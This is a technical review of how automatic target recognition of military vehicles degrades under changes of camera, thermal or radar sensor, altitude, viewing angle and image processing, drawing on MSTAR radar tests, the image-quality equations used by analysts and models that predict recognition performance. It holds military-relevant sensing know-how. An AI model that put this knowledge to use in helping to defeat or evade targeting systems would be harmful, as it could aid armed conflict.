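# How changes of sensor, platform and viewing geometry degrade automatic target recognition

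## How images of targets are formed and what can change

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds and identifies objects of military interest, such as vehicles, ships and aircraft, in data from a camera, radar or other sensor. Armies wanted it because night-vision devices, thermal imagers and radars had begun to produce more imagery than soldiers could look through. *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition* (Ratches, Walters and colleagues, 1997) reviews ten years of this work in US Army laboratories and defines the military terms. Detection means telling an object from its background, classification means telling a tracked vehicle from a wheeled one, recognition means telling a tank from an armoured personnel carrier, and identification means naming the exact type. Machine-learning researchers often use only two terms. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou,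 Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the radar branch of the field, uses "detection" for finding where a target is and "classification" for deciding what it is.

Recognisers of the early 1980s used features that engineers chose by hand, such as the length of an outline or the ratio of height to length. Most current recognisers are neural networks, which learn features from large sets of labelled images. Both kinds depend on the images used to develop them. Ratches and colleagues reported that the early systems performed significantly worse on targets and environments outside their training sets. Learned features have not removed this problem. In a US Air Force test of a much newer algorithm, accuracy fell to about 25 percent.

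An operating condition is any property of the sensor, the target or the environment that affects recognition. Many of these properties change in ordinary use while the recogniser stays the same. For example, a unit might fit a new camera to the same drone, fly higher to stay out of range, or have to send its video over a poorer radio link.

### From the scene to the model

An image passes through several stages before it reaches a recogniser. Light, heat or radar echoes travel from the scene through the air to a lens or an antenna, which gathers them. A detector turns them into numbers, and a processor on the platform turns the numbers into a picture. An encoder then compresses the picture to fit the radio link, and software at the receiving end unpacks it and usually resizes it to the dimensions the model accepts. If the model runs on the drone or satellite itself, the system may skip the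 encoder, the link and some of the processing.

Haze lowers contrast before light reaches the lens. The lens blurs the image, as does any movement during the exposure. The detector then samples the blurred image at a limited number of points and adds noise, and the encoder discards fine variation to save bits. *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026), a study of ship detection from satellites, simulates the early part of this chain in its physical order, with blur first, then sampling, then noise. *OmniEarth* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about satellite images, covers the whole chain with nine kinds of degradation, including compression and sensor failure.

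Information theory puts a limit on what later stages can repair. Write Y for the identity of the target, X for an image of it, and g(X) for anything that a processor computes from that image alone. The data-processing inequality states that

I(Y; g(X)) ≤ I(Y; X),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Sharpening or enlarging a picture can make it easier for a given model to use, but it cannot bring back evidence about the target that the lens or the sampling removed. Software that fills in plausible detail takes that detail from other images.

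### Visible, thermal and radar images

A visible-light camera, the commonest electro-optical (EO) sensor, records light that the target reflects. Each pixel collects charge while the shutter is open. Jungerman, Sadekar and colleagues (2026), in *VisionSIM*, a simulator of robot sensors, write the result as

I = Γ( min( ∫φ dt, FWC ) + N ).

Here φ is the arriving light, the integral runs over the exposure, FWC is the full-well capacity (the charge at which a pixel saturates), N is noise, and Γ covers everything the camera does afterwards. For this later processing, *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) lists noise removal, demosaicing (which works out full colour from pixels that each record only one colour), colour conversion, tone mapping and compression, and says that a modern camera can have hundreds of proprietary steps. These steps are meant to produce a picture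 that suits human viewers, as *VisionISP* (2019) points out, and two manufacturers may produce different ones.

Changing the tone curve alone can greatly change a target's pixel values. *Useful Calculations*, in the documentation of the sensor-modelling program pyBSM, gives the pixel value of a surface as r^(1/γ) × (2^B − 1), where r is the fraction of light the surface reflects, B is the number of bits per pixel and γ sets the shape of the curve. A vehicle that reflects 20 percent of the light has a pixel value of about 123 out of 255 with the common γ of 2.2, and 51 with a γ of 1. The change in γ cuts the vehicle's pixel values by more than half but removes hardly any detail.

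A thermal infrared camera records heat that objects emit, so it works in the dark. Its two usual bands are the mid-wave, at 3 to 5 micrometres, and the long-wave, at 8 to 14 micrometres. Water in the air absorbs radiation between these bands (*Meta-optical Imaging at Thermal Wavelengths*, 2024). Long-wave images consist mainly of emission from objects near ambient temperature, while mid-wave images also contain some reflected sunlight. How strongly a surface emits at a given temperature depends on its emissivity, which varies with the material and the band. For that reason, *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024) treats conversion from one band to another as a very hard problem. Besides the target's emission, the detector receives background heat by way of the target and radiation from the air path, the lens and the inside of the camera (*Dual Band Thermal Videography*,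 2025).

Temperature also depends on what happened minutes or hours earlier. Jungerman and colleagues simulated ceramic, steel and aluminium cups in the four seconds after they were filled with hot tea. The cups warmed at visibly different rates because their thermal diffusivity, which governs how fast heat spreads, differs widely, from 2 square millimetres per second for ceramic to 97 for aluminium. Similarly, a tank that has just stopped looks rather different in a thermal image from one that has stood cold all night. The microbolometer, the usual long-wave detector, also takes time to warm and cool, and this lag blurs anything that moves.

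Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) provides its own illumination by sending microwave pulses sideways from a moving aircraft or satellite. It sorts the echoes by delay, which gives each reflector's range, or distance from the radar. A single antenna gives very poor detail in the direction of flight. NASA's *Get to Know SAR* gives the example of a 10 m antenna that operates at a wavelength of 10 cm from an altitude of 1,000 km and has a beam 10 km wide on the ground. But each point stays in the beam for many pulses, and a computer combines their echoes to obtain the resolution of an antenna 10 km long. In theory this resolution is 5 m, half the length of the real antenna. In the image, metal corners that send the pulse straight back appear as bright points, and smooth surfaces that deflect it appear dark. Speckle, a grain caused by interference among the many small reflectors within one resolution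 cell, covers the rest.

Because a radar measures distance, the top of a tall object, which is nearer to the antenna than its foot, appears too close to the radar in the image. This effect is called layover. In a camera image, tall objects lean away from the sensor instead, as Natural Resources Canada's *Radar Image Distortions* notes. A tall object also casts a radar shadow behind it, where the image contains no information because no pulse arrives. The lengths of the layover and the shadow depend on the depression angle, the angle below the horizontal at which an airborne radar looks at the target. On flat ground, an object of height h lays over by h × tan(depression angle) and casts a shadow of length h / tan(depression angle). For a vehicle 2.5 m high, both are 2.5 m at 45 degrees. At 15 degrees, the layover shrinks to 0.7 m and the shadow grows to 9.3 m.

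A target's radar image also depends on wavelength and polarization. According to NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?*, an X-band pulse (about 3 cm) over forest mostly meets the leaves at the top, while an L-band pulse (about 23 cm) reaches the large branches and trunks. A vehicle under trees may therefore appear in only one of the two images. Polarization is the orientation of the wave, horizontal (H) or vertical (V), with one letter for the transmitted pulse and one for the received echo. HH responds most to double bounces, such as those off the ground and then a wall, VV to rough surfaces, and the mixed pairs to foliage. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a radar dataset of vehicles, shows that band and polarization significantly change the ratio of strong to weak points on a target; the side of the target facing the radar also changes their pattern. Even a single satellite, TerraSAR-X, has several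 modes with different resolutions, and speckle does far more harm in the coarse ones, according to *SARFormer* (2025). *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (2026) adds that calibration and processing level can also make the same target look markedly different.

### Pixels on target

For a camera, much depends on the ground sample distance (GSD), the distance on the ground between the centres of neighbouring pixels. A larger value means less detail. If the camera points straight down, similar triangles give

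GSD = altitude × pixel pitch / focal length,

where pixel pitch is the spacing of the pixels on the detector. Take two drone cameras: a visible one with 2.4 micrometre pixels and an 8.8 mm lens, and a thermal one with 12 micrometre pixels and a 13 mm lens.

| Camera | Altitude | GSD | Pixels along a 7 m vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 100 m | 2.7 cm | 257 |
| Visible | 400 m | 10.9 cm | 64 |
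| Thermal | 100 m | 9.2 cm | 76 |
| Thermal | 400 m | 36.9 cm | 19 |

Switching from the visible to the thermal camera at 100 m reduces the number of pixels on a target as much as raising the visible camera to about 340 m. pyBSM also uses the formula in reverse, estimating a GSD of 4 cm from a picture in which a car about 4.6 m long spans 115 pixels.

The model may get far fewer pixels than the camera recorded. A detector 13.2 mm wide with 2.4 micrometre pixels has 5,500 pixels per row. If software shrinks the frame to 640 pixels wide for the model, the 64 pixels across the vehicle at 400 m become seven or eight. According to *VisionISP*, small but important objects such as pedestrians easily vanish at this step. Cutting the frame into tiles instead avoids the loss but requires more computation.

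Blur can make the real detail coarser than the GSD. A drone flying at 15 m per second moves 15 cm during a 1/100-second exposure. Without stabilisation, this motion smears the visible image over five or six pixels at 100 m, but fewer than two at 400 m.

Tilting the camera stretches the patch of ground that each pixel covers. Let θ be the off-nadir angle, measured between straight down and the sensor's look direction. At the centre of the picture the distance to the ground is altitude / cos θ, so the GSD across the look direction grows by a factor of 1/cos θ. Along the look direction the ground also slants away from the line of sight, so the GSD grows by 1/cos² θ. *Scales of oblique photographs updated* (Maset and Fusiello, 2024) derives both results by projecting the image onto flat ground and differentiating. At 45 degrees the factors are 1.4 and 2, and at 60 degrees they are 2 and 4. For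 the visible camera at 100 m and 60 degrees, the 7 m outline of a vehicle on the ground spans 128 pixels if the vehicle stands broadside and 64 if it points along the line of sight, the same as in a vertical view from 400 m. Because a real vehicle has height, its side comes into view as its roof narrows in the image, so the shapes change along with the pixel count.

The factors also differ away from the centre of the picture. On the vertical line through the centre, at an angle α above it, the stretch along the look direction is cos² α / cos²(θ + α). If a camera tilted by 45 degrees covers 15 degrees above and below its centre, the factor rises from 1.2 at the bottom edge to 3.7 at the top. The camera can therefore sample one truck three times as finely as an identical truck in the same frame.

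This arithmetic does not apply to SAR. ESA's *ERS Radar Course 2* explains that SAR resolution along the flight path does not depend on the distance to the target, although distant targets return weaker echoes, so noise affects the image more. Across the flight path, the resolution on the ground is the range resolution divided by the sine of the incidence angle, which on flat ground is the angle between the beam and the vertical (Meyer, 2019, *Spaceborne Synthetic Aperture Radar*). A more oblique view therefore makes the radar image finer, whereas it makes a camera image coarser. For example, a radar with a range resolution of 0.3 m resolves 0.6 m on the ground at an incidence angle of 30 degrees and 0.35 m at 60 degrees.

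### Lost detail and unfamiliar detail

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. In symbols, p_train(x, y) ≠ p_use(x, y), where x is an image and y is its correct label. The usual tests miss this shift because they split one collection at random, which puts images from the same cameras and altitudes in both the training and test sets. *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (2023) makes this criticism of most research on aerial detection.

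A shift can degrade recognition through information loss or training mismatch. In information loss, the image no longer contains the detail needed to recognise the target, however the model was trained. In training mismatch, the detail is present but in a form that was absent from the training data. Thermal images of a bridge over a river can show both within one evening. The bridge starts out warmer than the water. When it cools to the water's temperature, the contrast between them disappears, and no model can find the bridge in the image. Later the bridge becomes colder than the water and reappears with its contrast reversed. Its outline is complete again, but a model trained only on images of warm bridges over cool water may still miss it.

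Lost information calls for a better sensor, a longer lens, a closer approach, another waveband or, for the bridge, a different time of day. Mismatch calls for training on labelled images from the new conditions or, if these are unavailable, adjusting the model or the images. A mistaken diagnosis is expensive, because more labelled pictures of targets three pixels long will not make them identifiable, and a sharper camera will not correct a difference in tone curve. A successful remedy does not always reveal the cause, since flying lower both adds pixels and brings the target back to the size it had in the training images.

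Retraining is the more informative experiment. *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019) trained one network on ordinary processed colour images and another on unprocessed sensor data. By day, both detected cars about equally well, although the two kinds of image look extremely different to a person. An earlier study had found that processing mattered, but it started with a network pre-trained on ordinary colour images, so much of the effect was probably due to a mismatch with the pre-training images.

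*Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* applied the same logic to satellite images, using 47 scenes with more than 24,000 ships. It trained three detectors separately for every combination of blur, noise and GSD, so that training conditions always matched test conditions. Increasing the GSD from 1 m to 2 m still lowered the detection score by 3.9 to 7.8 percentage points, depending on the blur and noise. This drop is close to a measurement of information loss, though another architecture might get more out of the same pixels. Each result comes from a single training run, and neighbouring settings sometimes came out in the wrong order, so differences of a point or two mean little.

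### Scores

Classification studies usually report accuracy, the share of images that a model labels correctly. Detection studies report average precision (AP). A detector proposes boxes, each with a confidence value. A box counts as right if its intersection over union with a real object's box (the area the two share divided by the area they cover together) exceeds a threshold. Precision is the share of proposed boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects found. Both are recalculated as boxes are added, starting with the most confident, and AP is the area under the resulting curve of precision against recall. For example, if a scene holds four vehicles and a detector's four boxes are, in order of confidence, right, right, wrong and right, precision at the three right boxes is 1, 1 and 0.75. The missed vehicle contributes 0, and AP is the average of these four values, 0.69.

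AP50 sets the overlap threshold at 0.5 and AP75 sets it at 0.75, while plain AP, by the convention of the widely used COCO image collection, averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The choice of threshold matters most for small targets. In images from the thermal camera described above, a vehicle 7 m by 3 m measures about 76 by 32 pixels at 100 m and 19 by 8 at 400 m. A box shifted two pixels both horizontally and vertically has an overlap of 0.84 at 100 m but only about 0.5 at 400 m. Under AP75, the same error would therefore count as a hit at 100 m and a miss at 400 m.

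Retention is the fraction of its score that a model keeps when conditions become harder. In *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI*, the detector YOLOv5s had an AP50 at 1 m GSD of 0.412 with the mildest blur and 0.327 with the most severe, a retention of 79 percent. Retention does not show why a score fell, and it can be high for a poor model. A program that guesses among ten equally common classes is right 10 percent of the time under any conditions, so its retention is 100 percent.

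To separate the causes, studies need two more numbers. The training domain is the set of conditions behind the labelled training images, and the deployment domain is the set of conditions in use. The unadapted baseline is the score in the deployment domain of a model trained only on the training domain. The supervised ceiling is the score there of a model trained on labelled deployment images. If some method adapts the first model to the new conditions, then

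share of gap recovered = (adapted − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline).

Suppose a detector scores 80 in its training domain and 40 in the deployment domain, where a model trained with labelled deployment images scores 65. Training mismatch accounts for 25 of the 40 points lost. The other 15 come from information loss and anything else that makes the new scenes harder, such as denser clutter. An adaptation method that raises the score from 40 to 50 recovers 10 of the 25 points lost to mismatch, or 40 percent.

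The accuracy of the ceiling depends on the labelled set used to estimate it. A few hundred deployment images may give a ceiling that is too low, so that part of the mismatch is counted as information loss. An adapted model that draws on both domains can then exceed the ceiling, which gives a share above 100 percent. When the ceiling and baseline are close, one point of random variation can change the share greatly. A negative share means that adaptation made the model worse.

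## Classifying operating conditions and predicting recognition performance

To find out why a recogniser failed, an investigator first needs to know what changed. Radar researchers systematically listed such changes in the 1990s, when they planned the tests for MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a US programme to recognise military vehicles in SAR images. *Feature and Extractor Evaluation Concepts for Automatic Target Recognition (ATR)* (Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues, 1995) uses "factors" for everything that determines an image, and sorts them into three groups. Class factors, such as the target's type and orientation, are unknowns that the recogniser is designed to determine. Known factors, such as the depression angle, are available to it from the start. Noise factors, such as dents in the bodywork, are unknowns that it is not designed to determine.

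### Sensor, target and environment

The name "operating conditions" lasted, and the conditions came to be usually divided by origin into sensor, target and environment. *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, applies this division to the public MSTAR images. Its target conditions include the individual vehicle, its version, its configuration (whether it carries fuel barrels, for instance) and its articulation (whether the turret is turned or a hatch is open). The sensor conditions are depression angle and artificial noise. The only environmental condition is which of two collections an image comes from, the one near Huntsville, Alabama, in 1995 or the one at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in 1996. The division is partly a matter of convenience, since the azimuth angle, for example, depends on the vehicle's heading as much as on the aircraft's position.

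MSTAR's "extended" operating conditions were first devised to test a recogniser that used predictive models of its targets. Its designers could adjust these models to a new situation without retraining, whereas a recogniser that compares each image with stored examples can handle only the situations those examples cover. *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (Keydel, Lee and Moore, 1996) sets out the conditions that would test this ability, including every azimuth over a range of depression angles, changes in squint (how far ahead or behind the radar looks), articulated and reconfigured vehicles, partly hidden vehicles, and differences between vehicles of one type.

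Standard conditions are close to those of training. In the standard test on the public images, a recogniser trains on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and classifies images taken at 15 degrees. This change lengthens the radar shadow of the 2.5 m high vehicle from the previous section by about 1 m, whereas a test under extended conditions, at 45 degrees, shortens it by nearly 6 m.

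Wise and colleagues arranged such conditions into ten test "missions". The initial training set is deliberately narrow, with 72 images of a single T-72 tank at 17 degrees and 72 images of smooth natural ground. The first mission uses similar conditions. The tenth has several types of combat vehicle among small buildings and other man-made objects, with a truck and a bulldozer as distractors. A drop in score between these two missions could have many causes. Comparing the second and fifth missions is more informative because they differ only in the background.

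The MSTAR plan provides little coverage of sensor changes. Both collections used the same X-band radar, so even the extended tests on these images do not include a change of radar. A 2025 survey by Zhou and colleagues still lists recognition across frequency bands and resolutions as a goal for the field.

Whether a condition is standard or extended depends on the recogniser's training as well as on the sensor, target and environment. A depression angle of 45 degrees, for example, is an extended condition for a recogniser trained at 17 degrees but a standard one for a recogniser trained at 45. Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues (1997), in *Extensibility and other model-based ATR evaluation concepts*, therefore defined terms such as "accuracy" and "robustness" by the relationship between the test data, the training data and the conditions covered by the recogniser's models. Kahler, Blasch and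 Goodwon (2007), in *Operating condition modeling for ATR fusion assessment*, added the recogniser's training to sensor, target and environment as a fourth group of operating conditions. They wanted to predict the combined result of several recognisers, which can perform differently on the same image if their training differed.

### Clarity, uniqueness and conformity

Many conditions affect an image in similar ways. Haze and a poor lens both reduce fine contrast, although one belongs to the environment and the other to the sensor. Blackburn, Ross and colleagues (2011), in *Derived operating conditions for classifier performance understanding*, placed an intermediate layer between the direct conditions and the recogniser's performance. This layer, which came from an Air Force Research Laboratory evaluation centre, has three parts:

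- Clarity is the amount of relevant information in the sensor data.
- Uniqueness is how separable the object types are, both from one another and from objects unknown to the recogniser.
- Conformity is the relationship between the conditions of the test image and those represented in the training data.

A fall in clarity is close to the information loss described in the previous section. The harm it does depends on uniqueness. If blur hides the details of a turret, a tank may still be easy to tell from a lorry but impossible to tell from a similar tank.

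Conformity describes how familiar the conditions are, whereas training mismatch is an error that unfamiliarity causes. Low conformity does no harm if a recogniser still performs well, as it may at an unfamiliar angle. An unfamiliar condition may also reduce clarity. For example, if a recogniser trained on thermal images from 100 m is used at 400 m, a vehicle spans a quarter as many pixels, and both clarity and conformity fall. Retraining at 400 m restores conformity but not the missing pixels. A different tone curve, however, can lower conformity while leaving clarity almost unchanged.

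Blackburn and colleagues considered measures of clarity well developed because researchers had long studied image quality, mostly for human observers. They considered measures of uniqueness and conformity less well developed.

### Predictions for human observers

John Johnson's criteria, published in 1958, relate an observer's chance of success to the number of line pairs across a target. In a digital image, a line pair is two rows of pixels. *Structured Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2018), a study of how to choose sensors for a surveillance system, gives the probability as

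P = (n/n₅₀)^x / (1 + (n/n₅₀)^x), with x = 2.7 + 0.7(n/n₅₀).

Here n is the number of line pairs across the target's smaller dimension, and n₅₀ is the number that gives a 50 percent chance of success at the task. Detection has an n₅₀ of 1, and harder tasks have higher values. Suppose the thermal camera of the previous section views a 3 m wide vehicle from above, and the task has an n₅₀ of 4. At 200 m the vehicle is about 16 pixels, or 8 line pairs, wide, and the probability of success is 94 percent. It falls to about 50 percent at 400 m and 11 percent at 800 m, where the probability of detection is still 94 percent.

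The formula depends only on the number of pixels and the task. It has no terms for haze, noise, or whether the observer has seen that type of vehicle before.

Image analysts use a broader measure, the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS), which runs from 0 to 9 according to the tasks that an image supports. At level 6 an analyst can tell a saloon car from an estate car, and at level 8 can detect windscreen wipers. The General Image Quality Equation (GIQE) predicts the rating from properties of the sensor and the image. Valenzuela and Reyes (2019), in *Comparative Study of the Different Versions of the General Image Quality Equation*, give version 5, which the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency released in 2015, in metric form:

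NIIRS = 4.274 − 3.32 log₁₀(GSD) + 3.32 [1 − exp(−1.9/SDNR)] log₁₀(RER) − 2.0 [log₁₀(RER)]⁴ − 1.8/SDNR.

GSD is in metres. RER, the relative edge response, measures sharpness as the change in brightness across one pixel at an edge, as a fraction of the total change across the edge. SDNR is the difference in signal between a surface that reflects 15 percent of the light and one that reflects 7 percent, divided by the noise. The equation uses the sharpness and noise of the raw image to predict its rating after good processing.

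The images used for version 5 had an average RER of 0.41 and an average SDNR of 10.6. With these values, a GSD of 0.5 m gives a rating of 4.85, and each doubling of the GSD lowers the rating by one level, to 3.85 at 1 m. At 0.5 m, lowering the SDNR to 4.1 reduces the rating to about 4.3, the same as for a GSD of 0.72 m at an SDNR of 10.6.

Thurman and Fienup (2008), in *Analysis of the general image quality equation*, tested the effect of GSD using simulated images of an eye chart. The smallest readable type was 4 to 5 points in the original image, 8 to 10 points at twice the GSD, and 30 to 40 points at eight times the GSD. These results support the rule of one level per doubling of GSD, at least for reading letters in an image with little noise.

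The versions treat viewing angle differently. If a sensor at a fixed altitude turns from straight down to 60 degrees off-nadir, the distance to the ground doubles, which lowers the rating by one level. Version 4 also counts the full stretch of each pixel over the ground, for a total loss of about 1.5 levels. Version 5 gives a total loss of 1.25 levels because it allows for the detail that becomes visible on the vertical sides of objects. Valenzuela and Reyes also found that version 3 gives ratings about 0.3 higher than version 4 for the same inputs.

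All the versions are regressions fitted to analysts' ratings of particular sets of images. Version 4 drew on 359 images and version 5 on only 49, all of them airborne. The standard error is about 0.3 of a level. Thurman and Fienup cite failures of version 4 outside the range of its data, including on very noisy images.

Cota, Florio and colleagues point out that the main drawback of NIIRS for engineers is its dependence on a human observer. Thurman and Fienup explain that the equation leaves out brightness, contrast and display scale because it assumes the viewer has the best settings for each image. A neural network normally has no viewer to adjust its input, and a change in brightness or scale may make an image unlike the network's training images. NIIRS therefore measures clarity but is a poor indicator of low conformity, and only experiments can establish how well its ratings predict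 a network's accuracy. For radar, *Predicting the effectiveness of SAR imagery for target detection* (Snorrason, Young and colleagues, 2011) gives separate equations for human analysts' ratings and for the performance of automated detection.

### ATR performance models

An ATR performance model predicts the output of a recogniser, not a person. Ross, Baker and colleagues (2016) explain in *ATR performance modeling concepts* that a recogniser takes in sensor data and produces decisions about the scene, while a performance model takes in operating conditions and produces the probabilities of those decisions. A mission planner might enter a vehicle type, a resolution and a depression angle, and get the probabilities that the recogniser will detect the vehicle, identify it correctly or mistake it for something else.

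No planner can specify every condition, so the model has to average over the rest. If c stands for the conditions that the user enters, z for the hidden ones and r for the recogniser's report, then

P(r | c) = Σ P(r | c, z) P(z | c),

where the sum runs over the possible values of z. Suppose a recogniser identifies a tank 90 percent of the time with its hatches closed and 50 percent of the time with them open. If 10 percent of the tanks in a test have open hatches, the average is 86 percent. If half the tanks in the field have open hatches, it is 70 percent. A prediction of 86 percent would then be wrong even if the sensor and the viewing angle were exactly as planned.

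Early performance models started from theory. In *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, a review for the US Department of Defense, Dudgeon (1998) hoped that such models would show the best performance any recogniser could achieve in a given situation. A buyer could then compare existing algorithms with that limit and decide whether to pay for a better algorithm or another sensor.

Dudgeon describes two main approaches to predicting recognition performance. The Bayesian one assigns probability distributions to the radar signatures of targets and backgrounds, and calculates how much the distributions overlap. The other, based on information theory, treats the sensor and its processing as a noisy communication channel and calculates how much information about the target's identity survives. Both need accurate distributions, but analysts often assume Gaussian ones because they make the mathematics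 manageable. Real backgrounds tend to produce extreme values more often than a Gaussian distribution would. If a detector's threshold lies four standard deviations above the mean, a Gaussian background exceeds it about 3 times in 100,000. A background with a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, exceeds it about 175 times in 100,000 with the same mean and standard deviation, so a Gaussian model of that background would underestimate false alarms by a factor of more than 50.

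Later models of this kind include backgrounds with heavier tails. *Quantifying System-Level Performance Bottlenecks in Hyperspectral Target Detection* (2026) models the detection process from the scene to the detector's score, for sensors that record many narrow bands of light. In 28,000 simulated scenarios, the most important bottleneck was haze that reduced visibility to between 2 and 6 km. The share of a pixel that the target fills ranked second, with a critical range of 15 to 35 percent, and the heaviness of the background's tails ranked third. These thresholds apply to the simulated airborne sensor.

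Other researchers fit models to the results of trials. Ralph, Eaton and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluation Testbed for ATD Performance Prediction (ETAPP)*, ran a detection program called GENIE Pro on 80 mid-wave infrared images and tried to predict its results from measurements of each image, such as clutter, edges and contrast with the background. They then added a simple measure of conformity for each measurement M, |M − M_train|, which is the absolute difference between its value in the test image and its average in the training images. The table gives the share of the variation in the results (R²) that the regressions accounted for.

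| Predicted result | Image measurements only | With distance from training images |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of detection | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| False alarms per image | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| Combined score | 0.21 | 0.72 |

The improvement suggests that unfamiliarity affected the detector separately from image difficulty. The size of the improvement is less certain because Ralph and colleagues selected the best predictors from a large pool and calculated these figures on the same images they used for fitting, which tends to exaggerate the benefit of a larger pool.

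Scherreik (2024), in *Classifier models for SAR ATR performance prediction*, replaced hand-built formulas with general-purpose machine learning. The predictor learns from earlier trials how operating conditions affect the recogniser's success, then estimates the probability of success under new conditions. Scherreik compared logistic regression, neural networks, random forests and Gaussian processes on accuracy and calibration. If a predictor is well calibrated, the recogniser succeeds in about 80 percent of the cases given an 80 percent chance of success. The trials used synthetic radar data, which are far easier to obtain over many conditions than measured images. However, a predictor trained on synthetic data can be well calibrated for simulated images and still be wrong about real ones. The choice of conditions to simulate also matters, and Stephens, Ross and colleagues (2024) studied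 it in *Operating condition sampling strategies for evaluating ATR performance*, using experiments with differences in azimuth and depression angle.

A recogniser's own confidence can provide an estimate of its error rate without a list of operating conditions. The simplest method averages 1 minus the highest class probability over all outputs, so a detector that is 95 percent confident on average has an estimated error rate of 5 percent. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) explains that average confidence may exceed accuracy in new surroundings, in which case the method underestimates the error rate. More generally, unlabelled data and the detector's outputs do not determine its true performance without further assumptions. For example, the same warm spots in a thermal image could be lorries in one valley and sunlit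 rocks in another, and the detector would then have different error rates in the two valleys despite giving identical outputs.

### Interactions, missing combinations and new recognisers

A performance model cannot subtract a fixed amount for each operating condition, because the effect of one condition can depend on another. This is true even of the GIQE, the equation for human analysts. In version 5, a fall in SDNR from 26.7 to 4.1 lowers the predicted rating by 0.64 of a level at an RER of 0.54 and by 0.88 at an RER of 0.31. Noise does more harm to a blurred image because it limits how much processing can sharpen it. Tests that vary blur and noise separately would miss this extra loss.

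Testing every combination of operating conditions is rarely possible. Even with a fixed background and radar, there are 92,160 combinations of ten vehicle types, 72 azimuths (one every 5 degrees), four depression angles and five features that can each be present or absent, such as an open hatch or a fuel drum. The public MSTAR set has 17,096 target images, spread unevenly. Wise and colleagues left articulated vehicles out of their missions, which used depression angles of 15 to 17 degrees, because the collection had no images of them at those angles. A model fitted to these data has to extrapolate the effect of an open hatch at 15 degrees from images taken at steeper angles.

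More images do not necessarily fill such gaps. SoS-VO's *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* describes an aircraft recogniser that lost accuracy when trained on 21,151 images and tested on another set of 10,849. Training on the smaller set and testing on the larger one caused no drop. Comparing the combinations in each set could have predicted this result.

A model fitted to one recogniser may also fail for another. Ralph and colleagues repeated their analysis with eCognition, a program that divides an image into segments and applies expert-written rules. Its overall detection and false alarm rates were similar to those of GENIE Pro, but it failed on different images. The best predictors also differed, and R² was only 0.23 for detection, 0.50 for false alarms and 0.42 for the combined score, even when the candidate predictors included distances from the training images. The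 number of pixels on target helped to predict detection by GENIE Pro but not by eCognition. Ralph and colleagues concluded that a single predictor for all detectors was unlikely. A theoretical limit of the kind Dudgeon wanted applies to every recogniser that uses the same data, but it gives only the best possible result, and a particular network may perform far worse in conditions absent from its training.

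## Radar collections that vary angle, frequency band and polarization

The most direct way to measure how a radar condition affects recognition is to image known vehicles repeatedly while changing that condition, then train a network on one setting and test it on another. Radar teams can do this because they can park a vehicle, record its exact type and fly past at chosen angles.

### Why a radar signature changes with angle

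A vehicle's radar signature is the pattern of echoes in its image. Most of it comes from scattering centres, which are corners, edges and plates that return strong echoes. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, give a common model that adds up the echoes of all the centres at frequency f and azimuth φ:

E(f, φ) = Σ Aᵢ (jf/f_c)^αᵢ × exp[−j(4πf/c)(xᵢ cos φ + yᵢ sin φ)] × sinc[(2πf/c) Lᵢ sin(φ − φ̄ᵢ)] × exp(−2πfγᵢ sin φ).

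For scattering centre i, Aᵢ is the strength of the echo, (xᵢ, yᵢ) is the centre's position, Lᵢ is its length and φ̄ᵢ is the direction it faces. The exponent αᵢ depends on the centre's shape and sets how the echo varies with frequency, while γᵢ describes gradual changes with angle. The radar's centre frequency is f_c, c is the speed of light, j is the square root of −1, and sinc(u) is sin(u)/u.

The sinc factor makes some scattering centres appear and vanish as the viewing angle changes. A straight edge 3 m long gives its strongest echo when the radar faces it squarely. At a wavelength of 3 cm, the factor falls to zero when the radar is 0.3 degrees off, and beyond that the edge returns only weak echoes. A corner where three plates meet has zero length in the model, so its echo lasts over a much wider range of angles, until another part of the vehicle hides it. Zhou and colleagues note that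 fairly small changes in azimuth or depression angle can change which centres dominate. Images of the same vehicle type then vary more, and different types become harder to tell apart.

Depression angle also moves the centres that remain visible. For the 2.5 m high vehicle of the earlier examples, the full range of angles gives:

| Depression angle | Layover of the roof | Length of the shadow |
|---|---|---|
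| 15° | 0.7 m | 9.3 m |
| 30° | 1.4 m | 4.3 m |
| 45° | 2.5 m | 2.5 m |
| 60° | 4.3 m | 1.4 m |

Between 15 and 60 degrees, the roof moves 3.7 m towards the radar relative to the wheels. That is about 24 resolution cells at a resolution of 0.15 m, which is a large distortion for an object only a few metres long.

Parked aircraft show the effect of azimuth well because they often stay in place between satellite passes. *Generalization in deep learning-based aircraft classification for SAR imagery* (Pulella, Sica and colleagues, 2024) compares images of aircraft of the same type, parked in the same slots and facing the same way. The satellite took one image while flying north and another while flying south, and the two signatures look drastically different.

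### MSTAR

For more than 25 years, most radar recognition studies have used the public MSTAR images of ten military vehicles. The images have a resolution of 0.3 m and show each vehicle at about every degree of azimuth. Keydel and colleagues explained that MSTAR's planners had expected changes in viewing angle to alter signatures profoundly. The standard test changes the depression angle by only two degrees, from 17 degrees in the 3,671 training images to 15 degrees in the 3,203 test images, and deep networks now score about 99 percent on it.

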